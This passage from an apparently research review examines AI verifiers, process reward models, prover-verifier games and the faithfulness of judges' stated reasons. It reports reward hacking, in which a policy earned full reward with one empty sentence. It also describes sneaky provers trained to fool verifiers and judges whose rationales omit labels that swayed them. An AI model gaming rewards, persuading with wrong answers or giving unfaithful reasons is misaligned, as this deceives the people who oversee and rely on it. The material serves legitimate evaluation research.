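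*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) adapts the method to a verifier that looks for faults in images. It compares written explanations with boxes drawn around the fault, and reports that the verifier performed substantially better when boxes were combined with separate training objectives for the verdict and the reasons. This supports rewarding reasons as well as verdicts, but suggests that written explanations and a single multiplied reward may not be the best way to do it.

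### Right verdicts that miss the error

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics. Experts read each proof in full and recorded the first fatal error, which breaks the argument, and any earlier errors that a small correction would fix. One proof was meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is fixable. Step 9 is fatal because it treats the only candidate as the minimum without proving that a minimum exists. A verifier that rejects the proof only because of step 5 gives the right verdict but misses the fatal error.

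Another model, gpt-oss-120b, grades each verifier's reasons by comparing them with the experts' notes. For a flawed proof, the verifier gets 1 if it found every relevant error without making significant false claims, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but was otherwise imperfect, and 0.5 if it rejected the proof but missed the fatal error. A wrong verdict gets 0. People agreed with these grades 96.7% of the time, which is plausible because the grader can rely on the experts' notes instead of judging the mathematics itself.

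When only the verdict counted, the models rejected 57.5% of the flawed proofs on average. When the reasons counted too, their average score on those proofs was 45.2%, 12.3 points lower. The models behaved the same way in both cases, so a reward did not cause the drop. The drop also doesn't measure the share of rejections with bad reasons, because a correct rejection gets at least half credit whatever its reasons. Correct rejections earned an average of 0.79 points each.

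*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar but stricter test. A grading model checks whether each reported error matches the specific defect that expert referees found, and gives no credit for only flagging the right part of the proof.

### Training on verdicts and on reasons

Kong and colleagues also used the four-level grade as a reward. They trained one copy of Intern-S2-Preview-35B on verdicts alone and another on the grade, then tested both on 94 proofs that neither had seen in training. To summarize the results, they use balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of valid proofs accepted (A) and the share of flawed proofs rejected (R):

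balanced F1 = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The untrained model accepted 76.1% of valid proofs and rejected 51.6% of flawed ones. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 76.1 × 51.6 / 127.7, or 61.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 63.9. Balanced F1 falls further below the average as the two rates move apart, and it is 0 for a verifier that accepts every proof.

The table gives the results for the trained versions. Each row after the third adds another change to the verifier in the row above. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c), which is lower when a verifier rejects more readily.

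| Verifier | Valid accepted (%) | Flawed rejected (%) | Balanced F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 1.00 | −0.09 |
| More expert-labeled proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| Repaired valid proofs | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 1.63 | 0.08 |
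| Eight checks per proof | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Both rewards made the model reject more proofs, valid and flawed alike. With the reward for verdicts and reasons, it accepted 10 percentage points fewer of the valid proofs and rejected 20.5 points more of the flawed ones, so its overall accuracy would have fallen on any test where more than about two-thirds of the proofs were valid. The copy trained on verdicts alone accepted even fewer valid proofs, and its accuracy would have fallen on any test where more than about 60% were valid. An auditor who compared the first model only with its untrained version would miss this, and might attribute a loss of accuracy to the reward for reasons.

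Adding the reward for reasons raised acceptance of valid proofs by 0.6 points and rejection of flawed ones by 4.8 points. It had also usually helped the judges that compare two answers. Verdicts were scored against expert labels, so the model that supplied the reward had no influence on the scoring. But the 4.8-point gain amounts to fewer than five of the 94 proofs and could easily be due to chance. The comparison measures only verdicts, so it does not show whether the verifier's reasons improved.

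This reward for reasons gives the verifier an incentive to be more lenient, though a different one could make it stricter. Correctly accepting a proof always earns 1, while correctly rejecting one earns only 0.5 if the verifier can't find the fatal error. Suppose the verifier can't find an error but thinks the proof has only a 40% chance of being valid. Accepting would earn 0.4 on average, and rejecting would earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With a verdict-only reward, rejecting would be better because it would earn 0.6. But in the experiment, the threshold for accepting a proof barely changed between the two versions of the reward.

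### Over-strict grading

A verifier is over-strict when it rejects a valid proof because of something that doesn't matter, such as an omitted routine step or unusual notation. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set of 888, and that 94 of these rejections were over-strict. The untrained Intern-S2 model was much more lenient. It rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

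Some of this strictness may come from the task. Verifiers are instructed to judge conservatively when a step lacks justification. Experts also label a proof incorrect if it has even one fixable error, such as a slip in notation, but not if its notation is merely unconventional. Two careful mathematicians could disagree about whether a proof's notation is wrong or just unconventional.

Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to be stricter graders. On 31 doctoral-level problems used for both tasks, they tended to reject more flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Because this comparison is between different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

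The training data also made the Intern-S2 verifier stricter. Kong and colleagues asked experts to label the proofs on which earlier verification attempts disagreed, and most were flawed. Adding more of these proofs to the training data raised the share of flawed proofs rejected to 79.8% but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted to 56.8%. The verifier's sensitivity, its ability to tell valid proofs from flawed ones, hardly changed.

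To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then kept the repairs that both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. Adding about 1,200 repaired proofs raised acceptance of valid proofs from 56.8% to 81.4% and lowered rejection of flawed ones by only 2.8 points. Sensitivity rose from 1.01 to 1.63, so in this experiment balancing the training examples helped more than adding a reward for reasons, which raised sensitivity by 0.15.

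The last change was to check each proof eight times and accept it only if every check approved. Rejection of flawed proofs rose to 85.0%, while acceptance of valid ones fell by two percentage points. If each check had independently approved 81.4% of valid proofs, all eight would have approved only 19% of them. The checks must therefore usually have rejected the same valid proofs.

### Do step-level reward models respond to logic or style?

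Rewarding process helps only if the grader can recognize good process. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five step-level reward models on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. They repeated earlier steps, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or added confident words such as "clearly". None of these changes should affect whether a solution is correct.

Confident words had little effect, but padding and reordering had more. The correlation between Math-Shepherd-7B's scores and correctness was 0.38, and it fell by 0.13 with padding and 0.15 with reordering. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, padding raised the score of 47.6% of solutions by more than a tenth. Some of the effect of reordering may be legitimate, because human checkers judged that 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions no longer made sense. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but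 people checked only 500 altered solutions in total.

Padding can work because of how a model combines its step scores. If it averages them, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the score by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps)

Suppose the steps in a six-step solution score 0.5 on average, and someone adds two restatements that score 0.9 each. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, though the solution is no better. Using the lowest step score instead would prevent this but create a different weakness.

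In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) exposed that weakness by training a small policy on hard competition problems, with a step-level reward model's scores as the only reward. When they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so no step received a low score.

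With another reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain survived rewording, but it is not evidence of sound reasoning because accuracy stayed so low.

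Before training, a test of style had shown little sign of later problems. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed the scores of two step-level reward models by less than 0.1. Both models were less reliable at detecting broken logic, such as a false assumption or a solution to a different question, though the paper's text and summary table conflict on which model missed the mismatched questions. In the table, removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for one model and 0.20 for the other.

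These models give numbers without written reasons, but style can also sway verifiers that explain their grades. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that gave too much credit to proofs with a polished structure and technical vocabulary. One such proof made an elaborate argument that requires paths not to cross, but never checked that they don't. The grader also made errors in the other direction, giving over one point too little in 12.2% of cases and over one point too much in 10.8%.

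In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to exploit a fixed grader. A verifier rewarded only for its written reasons could learn to exploit its meta-verifier in the same way. Adding a reward for the final result limits this, because a sentence that solves nothing would not earn the reward for a right answer. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reward for this reason, and both DeepSeek and Kong and colleagues did so when they trained their verifiers.

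## Does making reasoning easier to check make it less accurate?

Making reasoning easier to check can make it less accurate, but it doesn't always. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for writing solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. The trained model gained only about half as much accuracy as one rewarded just for right answers. Researchers call this lost accuracy the legibility tax. In a later experiment, one model solved each problem and another rewrote the solution to make it easier to check, which preserved nearly all the accuracy. These models solve problems instead of judging answers, so the results apply to evaluators only by analogy.

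### A game between provers and a verifier

The method comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that in such a proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it. Cem Anil and colleagues adapted this idea to train neural networks in 2021, and Kirchner and colleagues applied it to language models that write out solutions.

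The game has three roles. The helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones. The verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct, without giving reasons. One large model from the GPT-4 family plays both provers, following different instructions for each. In the main experiment, the verifier is a model from the same family pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation.

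In each round of the game, a fresh verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh prover then trains against that verifier, taking the helpful or the sneaky role at random. Solutions that fool one verifier therefore become training data for the next.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's errors change between training rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round one, the sneaky prover multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. By round three, it makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, then does the remaining arithmetic correctly and gets 75.

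The prover's reward depends on whether the solution is right and on how its score compares with the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table gives examples.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right | 0.1 below average | −1 | −1 |
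| Wrong | 0.1 below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that is slightly less convincing than average than for a wrong solution that is quite convincing. The researchers deliberately prioritized convincing the verifier over being correct because this made training work better. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the reward formula rather than from legibility itself.

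The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first. The helpful prover earned the verifier's score for a right solution and −2 for a wrong one, and the sneaky prover's rewards were reversed. The two provers soon wrote in different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of finding errors. They did not test these solutions on people.

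### What the game cost and what it gained

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover, rewarding it only for right answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

They then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. Everyone saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from the original model, two stages of correctness-only training, and the helpful provers. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because they had only right or only wrong solutions for them.

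According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when judging those from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. By the end of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

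Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the prover trained with the game and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, a tax of about 20 percentage points. If the game achieved half of the possible gain, as OpenAI reports, the original model must have solved about 40% of the problems.

That figure may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions more legible. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to follow. A fairer test would compare the legibility of the two provers' solutions when both solve 60% of the problems. The time limit also matters, because a longer solution is harder to judge in 45 seconds even if every step is clear.

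The result also depends on the verifier's size. Training went similarly with verifiers that used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. A verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were illegible. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

In theory, making reasoning easier to check need not make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues study an idealized game in which a prover can be any function from problems to solutions and the verifier commits to its strategy first. They prove that at any equilibrium, the helpful prover is always right, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real models have limited abilities and training may never reach an equilibrium, so they can still lose accuracy, depending on the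 model and training method.

A more extreme version of the game rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which made the prover less accurate. The researchers trained each prover until it got fewer than 20% of its training problems right. This usually took longer in later rounds, and against some of the larger verifiers, provers had not reached that threshold after 8,000 training steps. In a small pilot study with design flaws, people did not get better at judging the solutions from round to round.

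### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the original game, the model has to work out the answer and convince the verifier in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting these jobs between two models, one to reason in any form and another to turn the result into something people can check. Kim and Lee tested this idea, which they call a decoupled game.

They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, to solve school mathematics problems correctly, and then stopped changing it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution. Like the prover in the earlier game, the translator sometimes plays a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. In that role it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier is a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B.

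For each solution, the researchers sample four translations and calculate how many standard deviations each one's verifier score lies above or below the group's average. Call this number v. The honest translator's reward is:

- −2 if its final answer differs from the solver's
- −2 if the answers match but v is zero or negative
- +v if the answers match, v is positive and the solver was right
- −v if the answers match, v is positive and the solver was wrong

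The first rule keeps the translator from changing the answer. The last rule discourages it from making a wrong answer convincing, although it gets no information about whether the solver was right. In the theoretical version of the game, the honest translator would get a higher reward for being convincing even when the answer was wrong.

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Right answers (%) |
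|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could hardly have changed. This shows that a model can learn to rewrite solutions without altering the answers, but not that the rewrites are easier to check. Kim and Lee did no experiments with people. They read samples and judged that the translations became shorter and better structured over the rounds. They also tried a smaller verifier, but it improved legibility little further.

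Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because a translation could contain a completely different argument for the same answer and still count as faithful.

Their ordinary game also lost almost 35 points of accuracy, compared with 20 in the original game. They suggest that part of the loss may have come from making the prover write its solution without reasoning first. If so, letting one model reason privately before it writes might recover some accuracy without a separate translator.

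### Is hard-to-read reasoning more accurate?

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and researchers have compared the models' accuracy with how easy their reasoning is to follow. The results depend heavily on what counts as easy to follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much a model's reasoning helps a weaker model. They gave small models the first 2% of a piece of reasoning, then 4%, and so on, and checked at each length whether the small models could finish the problem. The score is the small models' average accuracy over all lengths. The study covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models.

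GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of answers right, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness. Comparing only the 12 models' overall ranks gives a correlation of about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The usefulness measure includes only problems that all the reasoning models solved, so it does not directly test whether a reader would notice a mistake.

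*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports much more favorable results. It had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning behind correct answers to difficult questions, and five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The same model can therefore score almost perfectly when a strong model grades how readable its reasoning is, but poorly when the test is whether a weak model can use that reasoning.

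*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found no consistent trade-off between models' ability and how informative their reasoning was to a monitor. For one small model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For another, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in coding.

Some reasoning that people find hard to follow is still useful for training models. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on different kinds of reasoning about the timing of events. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. But when 100 people each rated one kind of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's was rated lowest. It scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether people could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.84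 for short, correct explanations written by an algorithm. Models trained on those explanations were among the least accurate. DeepSeek-R1's text was also wordier, so the experiment does not show that being hard to read made it useful.

Experiments that force a model to reason more readably give better evidence of cause. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers to a set of Chinese mathematics problems. Blocking it from using English lowered its accuracy on these problems by 5.6 points, but raised its accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

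Li and colleagues also cite DeepSeek's report that DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when its training included a reward for keeping to one language. The reward was for readability, although a bilingual reader might have had no trouble with text that mixed languages. Such losses may be small if the model is trained on reasoning in the required language. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) trained a model on reasoning in English and ten other languages. On three tests, it reasoned in the user's language at least 95% of the time for those ten languages. It was only a few points less accurate than the best alternative, which often reverted to English.

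Illegible reasoning can also come from a technical fault. An earlier experiment found frequent gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test using a different company's servers. The share of samples rated highly illegible fell from 20.3% to zero, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. With about 300 answers in each test, the rise could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign that the gibberish had helped. The original experimenter agreed that a faulty setup had probably affected the earlier results.

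More recent models may show less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor could usually infer less about Astra's behavior from its reasoning than it could for the model's less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra's reasoning was longer. In two tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more than its predecessor's about information that had influenced them. The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show that greater accuracy caused the change.

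### What carries over to evaluators

The small verifier in the original game is a trained evaluator, and its verdicts became more accurate over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues gave each round's verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from that round's helpful prover and had it choose one. Later verifiers chose a right solution more often, and they were also harder to fool. But each later verifier had trained on more varied mistakes and was judging a different prover, so solutions being easier to check may explain only part of the improvement.

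The prover was the model that lost accuracy. An evaluator that writes its rationale before its verdict could lose accuracy in a similar way, because rewarding readable reasons could restrict the thinking that leads to the verdict. How much this matters depends on whether the verdict actually relies on the written reasons.

The game also used a different reward, a score for how convincing a solution looked to a verifier much weaker than the prover. Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues instead rewarded evaluators for matching the reasons given by experts or a stronger model, which usually raised verdict accuracy. The game's 20-point loss in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much an evaluator would lose.

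A developer could still apply the decoupled design to an evaluator by fixing the verdict first and having a second model explain it. Rewarding the explanation would then have no effect on the verdict's accuracy, so the developer would avoid any loss but also give up the gains that rewarding reasons has often brought. The second model would also have to defend wrong verdicts, as it would have on 43% of the test problems with Kim and Lee's solver.

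Even when the verdict is right, the explanation may be unrelated to how the evaluator reached it. If o3-mini chose its advertisement because of the emoji, a separate explainer could still cite the missing product name, and the reader could not tell that the emoji was the real reason.

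## Does writing out its reasons improve an evaluator's verdict?

Writing out reasons before the verdict usually helps an evaluator when a case needs careful checking, as in mathematics and code. In other cases it often makes little difference, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. The written reasons also tend to leave out things that affected the verdict, such as a label giving an answer's date.

Developers can let an evaluator reason before it decides, train it to reason well, or ask it to justify a decision it has already made. A language model writes text in order, so a justification that follows the verdict cannot change that verdict, although training on such justifications could change later verdicts. Most of the judges in the studies below are general-purpose models with no special training in judging, so the studies provide more evidence about letting an evaluator reason than about training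 it to reason well.

### Judging with and without thinking

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off, so the same model can judge a case with or without long reasoning. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They also tried other ways to help the judge with thinking off. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, and its computation relative to the plain judge.

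| Help given | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

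Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points. The seven examples raised it by 4.5 points and needed over four times as much computation as thinking. Nearly all of the gain from thinking came from the reasoning category (mathematics and code) and from hard chat, where the answers differ in subtle ways. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time and gained only one point.

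Thinking improved safety verdicts less than the examples or the rubric did. For the two smaller models, it raised safety accuracy by less than half a point, compared with about 10 points for average accuracy. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety verdicts depend on a specific policy, which a rubric can spell out. Thinking also didn't make up for the smallest model's lack of ability. That model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

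Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the answers swapped places, it was consistent in 91% of cases, up from 83% without thinking. When another model had padded the worse answer, it was consistent in 83% of cases, up from 74%.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without written reasoning on three benchmarks. With reasoning, overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for a 4-billion-parameter one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, and were small and sometimes negative on safety and knowledge questions. The reasoning judges used roughly 6 to 19 times as many tokens.

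Three of their cases show how the effect varies:

- Reasoning helped with a problem that required counting the factors of 7 in 50!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The reasoning judge calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and saw that answer B had undercounted the contribution of 49. The other judge preferred B for its detailed explanation.
- Reasoning was redundant when one answer attributed the color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose iron.
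- Reasoning hurt on a multiple-choice question about a medical examination. The reasoning judge dwelt on which tuning fork best tests vibration sense and chose the wrong answer.

In the medical case, the other judge chose the correct answer, but its stated reasons were that the answer was more detailed and settled on a single option. The judge may have been right by luck, so the case is weak evidence that reasoning made the judgment worse.

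The judges could not identify when reasoning was worth the extra computation. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to reason, the judges answered yes in more than 99% of cases.

### More reasoning can shift the threshold

The pattern is similar in newer and larger models. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models judge AI agents that operate a computer. For each step, the judge identified the agent's current subgoal and decided whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it and whether the step completed it. The table compares these judgments with human labels. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

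| Judge | Reasoning | Subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |
| | Low | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 |
| | Maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | None | 93.3 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| | Low | 94.9 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| | Maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 |

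Maximum reasoning gave the best average but the worst feasibility judgments. Human annotators marked subgoals infeasible in 15.3% of cases. Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, so reasoning seems to have made it even more inclined to assume that a subgoal could be done. Feasibility is also hard for people to judge, because a menu option may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened.

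A little reasoning was sometimes worse than none, as with Terra. The researchers suggest that a small allowance may cut the reasoning short.

### Brief explanations can make scores overconfident

An evaluator that scores answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score. If it gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, a program can take the most likely score, 7, or the average, 7.4. The average preserves slight preferences between answers that would otherwise tie.

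*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how a brief explanation before the score changes these probabilities. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the average in every case. Prometheus-2-7B is an open model specialized in evaluation.

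| Judge | Scores each answer, with explanation | Scores each answer, without | Picks the better answer, with explanation | Picks the better answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the judges scored each answer separately, by as much as 10.6 points for Prometheus. But explanations helped the three smaller judges pick the better of two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information about the model's uncertainty.

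A narrower spread of scores would be harmless if the explanation gave the judge good reason to be more confident. The researchers tested this using squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, its error was always lowest when it gave no explanation.

A judge that writes an explanation commits itself to one line of argument, which may be why its scores narrow. Across all the explanations it might have written,

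variance of the score = average variance within an explanation + variance between explanations

Suppose half of the possible explanations lead to scores around 6 and half to scores around 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance is 0.25 within each group and 1 between them, so the full standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12. After the judge writes one explanation, its score distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.5. Averaging the distributions from several explanations should restore the missing spread, but Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't test this.

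These results are compatible with the gains from thinking because the studies compared different things. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared a brief explanation with none, using one prompt for each setting and models from 2024. Zhang and colleagues compared long reasoning with a short explanation, since their prompt asked even the non-reasoning judge to explain its verdict. A judge may find the error that decides a case when it reasons at length, but a brief explanation may do little more than commit it to its first impression.

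### Training an evaluator to reason

Turning on a thinking mode draws on earlier training, which in open models was mostly about solving problems. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the skill carries over to judging. Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version was right 79.9% of the time and the Instruct model 67.3%, but the gap reflects both the extra training and the longer reasoning.

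*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B judges to reason at different lengths. Judges that reasoned at greater length agreed more often with a stronger model used as the standard. Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high rewards sooner but exploited its mistakes more. Training with the high-effort judge produced the best policies on average. The low-effort judge had less training data than the medium-effort one (about 125,000 examples against 165,000), which may explain some of the difference between those two.

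None of these comparisons included a reward for the quality of the reasoning. The reward-model experiments described earlier did include one, and both copies in each experiment could reason before deciding. Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts usually raised accuracy, but rewarding reasons alone could break the link between the reasons and the verdict.

### Do the reasons mention what changed the verdict?

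An auditor can use a cue test to check whether an evaluator's reasons are faithful. The auditor attaches an irrelevant label to an answer, sees whether the verdict changes, and checks whether the rationale mentions the label. If the label changed the verdict but the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale is at least incomplete.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. They labeled one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a verdict shift of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its rationales, but praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

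In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label. The table gives some of the results. A positive shift means the judge favored the newer answer or the one by an "educated" author. For ethnicity, it would mean favoring the author labeled Black.

| Label | Material | Judge | Verdict shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label (%) |
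|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Factual answers | Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46 |
| Date | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 |
| Date | Stories | Claude-3-Haiku | 71 | 0 |
| Author's education | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13 |
| Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46 |

Averaged over all judges and labels, the size of the shift was 18 points on factual answers, where only 10% of rationales mentioned the label, and 23 points on stories, where only 2% did. Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it mattered. Qwen3-235B often referred to the author's ethnicity, but its choices hardly changed overall. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure, so a small shift could hide individual effects. A date may be relevant to a factual answer, but it is harder to justify preferring a story because of its date.

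In both studies, the evaluators had to give their verdicts before their reasons, so the studies tested justifications of decisions already made. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a similar omission in a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. Statements about the consequences of its verdicts often made the judge more lenient, but a keyword search of 4,560 reasoning texts found no mention of those consequences.

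How a judge gathers its reasons may matter more than whether it gives any. *Faithful or Fabricated?* compared three procedures in five small judges. In the first, the judge gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, it used set criteria. In the third, it had to quote evidence before scoring and could not revise its notes. Most of the tests used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw false labels for who had written each summary, then the true ones. Their verdicts changed in 76% to 85% of cases under the first two procedures and in 5% to 22% under the evidence-first procedure.

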